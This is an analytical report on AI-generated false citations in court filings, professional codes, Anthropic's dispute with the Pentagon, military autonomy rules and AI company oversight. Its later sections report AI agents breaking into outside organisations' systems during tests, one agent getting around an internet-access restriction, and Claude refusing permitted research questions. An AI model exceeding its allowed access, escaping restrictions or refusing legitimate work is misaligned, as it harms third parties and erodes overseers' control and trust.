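In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds come from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

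Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 American cases in 2023 and 37 in 2024. Her later figures also show who was responsible and what the courts did:

| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented people | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Cases with a fine | 97 | 58 |
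| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 | 21 |

Most of the people responsible were representing themselves. Bar associations can't discipline them because they aren't members of the profession, but judges can still fine them or dismiss their claims. The pattern is similar in Britain, where *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a collection of confirmed and suspected incidents, provisionally attributes 64 per cent of them to people representing themselves and 18 per cent to lawyers.

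Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 90 per cent were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000. Lawyers in small firms often have heavy caseloads and nobody to check their work. But small firms also employ many of America's lawyers, and nobody knows how many of them use AI, so the figures don't show that they are more careless than lawyers in large firms.

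AI errors have also appeared in judges' orders. In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case after he issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used AI and that the judge called the errors "clerical".

### How courts respond

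Langham thinks these numbers show that judges have run out of patience. Some recent penalties support her, including the largest involving an American lawyer, $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. However, her own figures show that courts imposed a fine in 19 per cent of the 2025 cases and 9 per cent of the 2026 cases. The share referred to disciplinary bodies fell from 11 to 3 per cent.

Part of the fall may be temporary, because a judge often asks for an explanation first and decides on a penalty months later. Still, the average person caught in 2026 did not obviously face harsher treatment than one caught a year earlier. Courts also respond inconsistently. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a clerk found fabricated quotations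 in his first draft, the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

Judges tend to be more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer noticed his false citations before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct mistakes, but it can't make up for failing to read the cases.

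The fines alone are probably too small to make people check. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American cases that involved lawyers and for which the database recorded a sum of money. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee could earn $200 an hour on other work. Reading the 58 decisions in the Illinois brief would take her 14.5 hours and cost her $2,900 in lost earnings, so a $3,000 fine would make checking worthwhile only if she was almost certain to be caught. If her chance of a fine was 5 per cent, the expected fine would be $150.

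Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the threat to a lawyer's licence and reputation. By mid-October 2026, the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, or about one in five. The threat is needed only for lawyers who don't take pride in their work, but a code has to influence them too.

### Did lawyers become more careful?

Charlotin's worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He told Robert that better AI models and tools explain most of the decline, since hallucinations are mainly a technical problem.

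Some evidence supports his view. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a test of 20 models in which the newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The test has not been peer-reviewed, and it didn't cover court decisions.

The evidence on free models is less encouraging. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The models improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse, with 6.57 per cent of its citations false. If errors were independent, about half of all briefs with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one false citation. GPT-5.1 is no longer new, and later free models may be better,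 but people who can't afford a lawyer are likely to use free models.

A stricter code should reduce lawyers' share of cases, because it should help them more than people outside the profession, whereas better tools would help everyone who uses them. Lawyers accounted for 40 per cent of American cases in 2025 and 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2026. They were involved in about 105 of the roughly 252 American cases added to the database between late July and mid-October, or 42 per cent. So there is little sign that lawyers improved faster than people to whom the code doesn't apply.

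This comparison is crude. AI use may have grown faster among lawyers, so a steady share could hide real improvement, and self-represented people also heard about the fines. Still, the comparison makes it hard to credit the bar associations with the decline, and Charlotin's explanation fits it better.

### What the counts cannot show

The number of recorded cases depends on three things, of which the quality of the tools affects mainly one:

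$$R=N\times q\times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and $q$ is the share that contain false material. Of those, $d$ is the share that a court notices and discusses and that then reach the database. Nobody has measured any of the three.

Recorded cases fell by 19 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026. If the use of AI grew by half over that period and the detection rate stayed the same, the share of AI-assisted filings with false material would have fallen by 46 per cent. If AI use stayed the same but the detection rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the true number of filings with false material would have risen from 2,310 to 3,760.

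AI use has almost certainly grown, which suggests that the count understates the improvement. Errors could also have become easier or harder to detect. Opponents now know what to look for, and Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the judges in *Fletcher* observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may need an hour to find that a real case doesn't support the argument. As tools improve, automation bias may also make people less likely to check.

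The counts for the most recent quarters are also incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October, when it held 2,184, and 23 November. By then it contained only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier quarters. The third-quarter count was only 59 below the second, and part of that gap may close as more old decisions are added. One researcher maintains the list with some helpers, so the count also depends on how much time they spend looking for cases.

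The cases may still be rare. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares 955 documented American cases with about 40 million filed since 2023, or one in 41,000. Charlotin also thinks there aren't many. However, most of the 40 million may not have involved AI, and the 955 include only those in which someone got caught. The ratio therefore measures how often courts report the problem, and is weak evidence of how often lawyers who use AI file something false.

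### Medicine's guidance

Doctors have as much to lose as lawyers, since they need a licence, owe a duty to a particular patient and can face a malpractice claim. But much of the new guidance on medical AI is for institutions. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles, including respect for human autonomy and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. In 2024 the WHO added recommendations on models that can process text, images and other data. The WHO cannot discipline a doctor or hospital that ignores this guidance.

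The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has more influence. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to do seven things, including setting up a body to govern AI, training staff, monitoring each tool's performance after installing it, and reporting safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary. If the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to comply, and the commission already has inspectors who could check.

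There appears to be no medical counterpart to Charlotin's database, but this doesn't mean that doctors use AI more carefully than lawyers. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong because they had planted the errors. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepted from an AI system looks much like any other wrong diagnosis. The patient may recover anyway, or may never learn that a better doctor would have caught the mistake. Unless the patient sues, there is no opposing side with a reason to search the file for errors.

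Confidential reporting could reveal some of these errors, but only if staff recognise them, and the errors that cause harm are the ones staff overlook.

### What happened when developers read their code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the best-known professional society for people who work with computers. Its code of ethics tells members to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their decisions with those of a control group, and found no effect.

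With 168 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. It also tested only one way a code might work. The developers read a document once and then answered questions about imaginary situations in which nobody could punish them. Medical students, by contrast, learn to be careful over years spent among people who take the duties in their oath seriously, and they know what happens to those who don't. The result is good evidence against expecting a list of principles alone to improve staff decisions, but it doesn't tell us what effect the same code would have if combined with training and penalties.

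The ACM could not easily add those penalties. A lawyer who loses her licence has to stop practising, but a developer expelled from the ACM can keep writing software because most employers don't require membership.

### Does AI work lack what makes medical ethics bind?

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, argues that AI developers can't simply borrow the methods of medical ethics. By then, companies and governments had published dozens of lists of AI principles, many of which resembled medicine's. Mittelstadt thinks that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

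- common aims and a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history that has produced shared norms of good conduct
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional ways to hold people to account

The legal profession is a useful test of Mittelstadt's four conditions because it meets all of them. Lawyers owe duties to their clients and to the court, have centuries of shared norms, know how to check a citation, and can lose their licences. Hundreds of them still filed false material. The conditions may be necessary for a code to bind people, but they don't guarantee that it will prevent mistakes.

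The codes did affect what happened after the mistake. The judges in *Farris* could apply existing duties to a tool that nobody had imagined when those duties arose. They could identify the lawyer at fault, explain what he should have done and penalise him. If a developer had set up a chatbot that gave Farris the same false law, it would have been much harder to say which professional duty the developer had broken, and the developer would have had no licence to lose.

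Some of these conditions also matter more than others. Law's long history did little to stop people from using ChatGPT carelessly in 2023, when the profession had no customs for it. A young profession with a clear duty and a regulator might do better than an old one with neither. Most AI developers work for companies, so one who wants to follow a code may have to disobey a manager, whereas a doctor or lawyer can more easily point to a duty that the manager must respect.

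Mittelstadt's argument is about the people who build AI systems, but many operators already belong to a licensed profession whose code applies whatever tool they use. The gap is greatest for operators with no such profession, such as a shop owner who puts a chatbot on a website, or the benefits officer, who has a manager but no licence.

### What gives a code force

The evidence suggests that a code has most influence when a person who breaks it can lose a licence, when someone in particular suffers and can complain, and when other people can check whether the person complied. These conditions can differ between two duties in the same code:

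| Duty | Licence to lose? | Identifiable victim? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer must cite real decisions | Yes | The client and the opponent | Yes, from the public filing |
| A lawyer must keep clients' secrets out of an unsafe chatbot | Yes | The client | Rarely, as the client may never find out |
| A doctor must judge an AI's diagnosis independently | Yes | The patient | With difficulty, and often too late |
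| A scientist must cite real papers | Usually not | Readers in general | Yes, but few people have a reason to |
| A developer must avoid causing harm | Usually not | Often nobody in particular | Seldom, from outside the company |

The second duty, confidentiality, is as old and as important as the first, and the same bodies enforce it. But almost all the publicly recorded cases involve false citations, which any opponent can look up. Pasting a client's secrets into a chatbot leaves no trace in a court filing, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't show that lawyers are complying.

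Citations in scientific papers are easy to check, but hardly anyone has a reason to check them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that scientific papers and preprints contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, and that moderators and journals catch only a fraction. A separate audit of biomedical papers found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of those with fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. These figures come from searching whole archives, so they can't show whether scientists are more careless than lawyers, but they do show how seldom anyone holds scientists to account. A lawyer's opponent is paid to find her mistakes and can win the case by doing so, while a scientist's readers usually gain nothing from finding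 errors.

The benefits agency has no licence it can threaten to take away from its officers, but it could still give them a duty that others can check. It could require every refusal letter to quote the passage in the file that justifies the refusal, with a page number, so that the claimant can check it as an opposing lawyer checks a citation. An instruction to "use AI responsibly" would probably have as little effect as the ACM code did.

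Courts could also make the lawyer's duty easier to check. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished decision should attach a copy. The rule would apply to self-represented people as well as lawyers, and they would have to find the decision before they could attach it.

Liu and colleagues suggest in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that courts should screen filings automatically. They built a test from 1,300 legal excerpts, most of them from real briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every nonexistent case and 84 per cent of the real cases that a brief misrepresented. But it caught only 18 per cent of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. They deliberately made errors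 more common in the test than in real documents, so a court would also need to know how often the system raised false alarms.

Screening would reach the majority of filers whom no bar association can discipline. But it would miss some of the subtler errors, and a lawyer who knows the court's software will check her citations may feel even less need to read the cases.

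## Who can hold governments, armies and AI companies to norms?

Armies and AI companies mostly write their own norms for using AI, judge their own compliance, and can change the norms, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case answers to a judge and a licensing body. A supplier can forbid certain uses of its model, but this only works if the customer can't go elsewhere. When Anthropic tried in 2026 to hold the American military to two limits, the military turned to other suppliers and barred Anthropic from its contracts.

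### How a usage policy binds a customer

An AI company can enforce its usage policy by putting limits in the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring use for breaches, and cutting off customers who break the terms. Cutting customers off can be expensive. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

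Suppose a manager at a benefits agency asks Claude to pick out claimants who have criticised the government. Claude may refuse. If she rewords the request and gets her list, Anthropic may still notice the pattern of requests and suspend the agency's account. The agency could challenge the suspension in court, but it would have to work without Claude in the meantime.

Anthropic has much less power over an army. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the company put its limits on military use both in the contract and in safeguards built into Claude. But the Pentagon also runs Claude on classified networks. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that a federal judge found Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contractual limits there and could not directly see what the Pentagon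 did with the model.

| Means of enforcement | Ordinary customer | Military on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic writes them | The two sides negotiate them |
| Refusals trained into the model | Anthropic can update them at any time | Anthropic can change them only in a new version |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can look for breaches | Anthropic has no direct view |
| Loss of access | Anthropic can suspend the account | Anthropic can't switch off a model it has already delivered |

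Trained refusals also enforce some limits better than others. A model can fairly easily recognise a request to aim a weapon. Mass surveillance is harder to recognise because it may consist of millions of small requests, such as matching a phone number to an address, that look like ordinary office work. A model that refused all such requests would be useless, and the requests don't show what someone will build from the answers. A ban on mass surveillance therefore depends mostly on the customer complying with it.

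### Two refusals and a deadline

*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the dispute from a court petition. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude under a special usage policy for government. In September 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's involvement.

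After a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei reports that the Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and Claude as essential to it in the second. He refused on 26 February. The same day, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune.

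On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts if its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) puts the value of the lost partnership at $200 million and notes that the government had never used the label against an American company in this way.

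### The best case for each side

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon argued private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Voters can remove a government, Congress can cut its funding, and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If Congress has left a use lawful, a supplier that forbids it has in effect made a law for the army. An army with five suppliers might have to follow five different lists of forbidden uses.

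The argument is stronger when the limit is built into the model, because soldiers may discover it during an operation. If an air-defence crew relies on a model to identify incoming objects, and it stops responding because their request resembles something the supplier has forbidden, people could die because of a rule that no voter or commander approved.

Anthropic's best argument is that the law may not yet forbid what it should. Amodei gives the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. If an analyst needed two days to profile one person from such records, a thousand analysts could profile about 125,000 people a year, and would need more than 2,000 years to cover 260 million American adults. Congress had little reason to forbid something so impractical. If AI could do the work automatically, "all lawful uses"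 would include surveillance on a scale that lawmakers may never have considered.

Amodei objects to autonomous weapons for a different reason. He accepts that they may prove critical to national defence, but argues that today's AI is not reliable enough and that proper safeguards don't exist. He also says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

Anthropic's two refusals, one on weapons and one on surveillance, deserve separate answers. On weapons, a supplier can state its product's limits without taking over military decisions, as an aircraft maker does when it warns the air force not to exceed a certain speed. Anthropic probably knows more than its customers about how its models fail, but the Pentagon can run its own tests and has strong reasons not to field a weapon that endangers its own troops. On surveillance, Anthropic has no special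 expertise in balancing liberty against security. But the officials who want surveillance powers are also poor judges of whether they should have them, and people may never find out that someone has compiled a profile of them.

Congress could settle both questions, since it is elected too. Until it does, demanding that suppliers allow all lawful uses leaves the decision to the executive. A supplier's refusal doesn't overrule the government as long as the government can buy a similar model elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors. If only one company had a capable enough model, its refusal would amount to a veto, and the Pentagon's argument would be much harder to answer.

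In this case the Pentagon had other suppliers. By June, it had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was deploying OpenAI and Google systems on classified networks, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Amodei says the Pentagon had told AI companies it would contract only with those that accepted any lawful use. His refusal kept Anthropic out of work it objected to but probably did little to stop that work.

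### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views.

Lin relied partly on the government's conduct. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, officials had considered forcing it to supply its technology, and they later discussed using its new Mythos model for sensitive work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that none of this fitted "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Her order also covered eight other agencies that had formally decided to drop Anthropic's products, including the Treasury and the State Department. The government won on the same claim for several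 other agencies, such as NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

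Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that only its actions mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining important operations.

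Two legal analyses explain how the courts reached opposite results: Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
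| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, and excusable because the matter was urgent |
| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier, but not use this designation | Exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts |

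Much of the second case concerned the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the phrase comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and so must mean hostile manipulation. The majority disagreed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

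The courts also disagreed about what risk Anthropic posed to the Pentagon. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could build restrictions into later versions. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The evidence about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, unless the two sides are describing the same conversation differently.

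Judges in both cases called these models black boxes, meaning that nobody can fully see why they behave as they do. Rao raised this as a concern at a May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin reasoned that the same was true of every company's models, so Claude was no riskier than the rest. Lin is more convincing on this point, because a model from a supplier that accepts every lawful use can still refuse a request by mistake, and a commander would have just as little warning. The majority's argument is stronger on deliberate limits, because Anthropic had said openly that it would keep two such limits.

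On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings by its panels in three major cases since 2018.

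### What refusing now costs

If the September ruling stands, the government can exclude a supplier for its usage policy alone. According to Mondaq's analysis, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits may all count as "manipulation" if they could disrupt something the government wants to do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport contractor would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

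The ruling is narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. A company with a defence contract may have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work, but can generally use Claude in unrelated business. Lin's order still blocks the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Other AI companies will take this into account. Suppose a company thinks that refusing a term would lose it a $200 million contract and carry an even chance of a designation that costs it another $2 billion. Its expected loss from refusing is $1.2 billion, six times the value of the contract. A company might accept that loss over a use its managers find abhorrent, but it would be less likely to do so over a use that only worries them. Most difficult cases will be of the second kind.

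Employees can push AI companies to uphold norms. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain its business. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so staff who threaten to leave have some leverage. But this pressure works only while enough of them agree, and employees working on other products may never learn how the military uses a model.

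### Rules that armies write for themselves

The Pentagon has its own norm on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and, as of summer 2026, had last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding.

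The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, though many people believe otherwise. Its central requirement is a standard because it uses the word "appropriate", and the Pentagon applies that standard to itself. The reviews are a protocol, so they are easier to check, though the deputy defence secretary can waive them for urgent military need.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. Under the Pentagon's directive, a gun that picks its own targets while a soldier watches with a stop button is an autonomous weapon. Amodei's statement describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, so someone could argue that this gun isn't fully autonomous. If a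 contract used the term without defining it, each side could interpret it in its own favour.

The Pentagon has also begun to plan for a smaller human role. In April 2026 it quietly approved a new version of its guidance on choosing targets, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* republished. The guidance says that a human currently starts each action. It also describes future systems in which AI starts the action and a human monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

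Both accounts can be true, since the official described the present and the guidance describes a possible future. The change would matter because a strike that a soldier has to start doesn't happen if she is distracted or unsure, whereas a strike she only monitors goes ahead unless she notices a mistake and stops it in time. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people are bad at catching errors when no alarm sounds.

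The guidance calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them. Outsiders also can't easily check what it requires, because the latest public version dates from 2018. A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report. The Pentagon will still write, interpret and enforce whatever norm replaces the 2023 directive.

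There are signs that the Pentagon has not put much effort into enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, only three of the ten authorised jobs in responsible AI were filled. Meanwhile, Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that by early December its planners had deadlines to meet. The vacancies mean fewer people are in place to notice if someone breaks the directive, though they don't prove that anyone has.

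Norms between rival armies have even less formal backing. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no penalty for breaking it, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

It may hold anyway, because neither government gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But it covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If he orders a launch because he trusts the report, a human has made the decision and his country has kept to the statement. A stronger agreement would also cover the warnings and advice that leaders receive, but it would be harder to verify because outsiders can't tell how much a leader relied on a machine.

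### When the experts are the operators

AI companies running their own models should be among the most competent operators. Their staff built the systems, know the published research on how such systems fail, and have strong reason to avoid a scandal.

In 2026 several of their tests nevertheless went wrong. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest of these tests took place in April, Anadolu Agency reported. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to OpenAI's report, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

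These appear to have been failures of knowledge or care, since nobody has suggested that staff wanted the models to attack anyone. They show that even great expertise does little to prevent rare mistakes in large volumes of work. Staff who set up 5,000 tests and get 99.9 per cent right will still set up five wrongly. Someone who knows how a model learns also may not know how to tell whether a test environment is sealed, just as an expert on viruses may know little about laboratory ventilation.

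The delays are more worrying than the mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the attack before the operator had traced it to its own agents. The experts presumably believed their tests were contained, so they had little reason to look for damage elsewhere. For the same reason, an officer who trusts an accurate system stops checking its output.

These incidents are limited evidence. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of similar tests that went well. Less expert organisations might have done worse, or might never have noticed. Both companies also publicly disclosed their part in the incidents, which a company more worried about its reputation might not have done.

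Still, the incidents weaken the argument that AI companies need few rules because they understand the systems best. The companies need rules that guard against honest mistakes. One rule could require someone who didn't design a risky test to confirm, before it starts, that it is sealed off from outside systems. An outside team could also watch for signs of trouble beyond the test, where the designers are least likely to look.

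### Pledges, pauses and outside checks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its most capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of the meeting that led to Hegseth's deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came in the same week that Anthropic held firm on two limits for its customer.

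Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals might soon have all the most advanced models, and the world could be less safe than if Anthropic had kept going. But anyone could have predicted competition when the company made the pledge, and a precommitment is most useful when it becomes hard to keep. The pledge could not bind Anthropic in that situation because the company could rewrite its own policy.

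OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, though no binding pledge required them to. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around a restriction on internet access, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

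These pauses probably delayed the companies' work and cost them money, so they weren't just for show. But they came after the incidents, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. A company that is short of money or has just fallen behind a rival may decide differently.

Third-party evaluators could make such decisions easier to check. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding them in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see a badly designed test before it runs, while an outside auditor may only read about it later. But embedded evaluators can also grow too close to the people they evaluate. Their independence will depend on who pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

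On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That anger can be a powerful threat, as Anthropic had discovered, but a president can direct it at a company that keeps its safeguards as easily as at one that neglects them.

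Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which makes outside scrutiny a legal matter rather than a voluntary one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' sales, so a company that expects to lose months by delaying a model might decide to risk the fine. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market may therefore be the stronger deterrent.

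### Who can enforce each norm

| Norm | Who can enforce it | Who can change or drop it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's usage policy | The company, as far as it can see and control the use | The company, or both sides if they negotiated the terms |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Nobody | Either government |
| An AI company's safety policy, including any pledge to pause | The company | The company |
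| Embedded outside evaluators | The company, unless a contract gives the evaluators rights | The company, within the terms of any contract |
| White House accord | No court; the president can apply pressure | Any company that signed it |
| Illinois's audit law | The state | The state legislature |
| EU's AI Act | The European Commission and national authorities | EU lawmakers |

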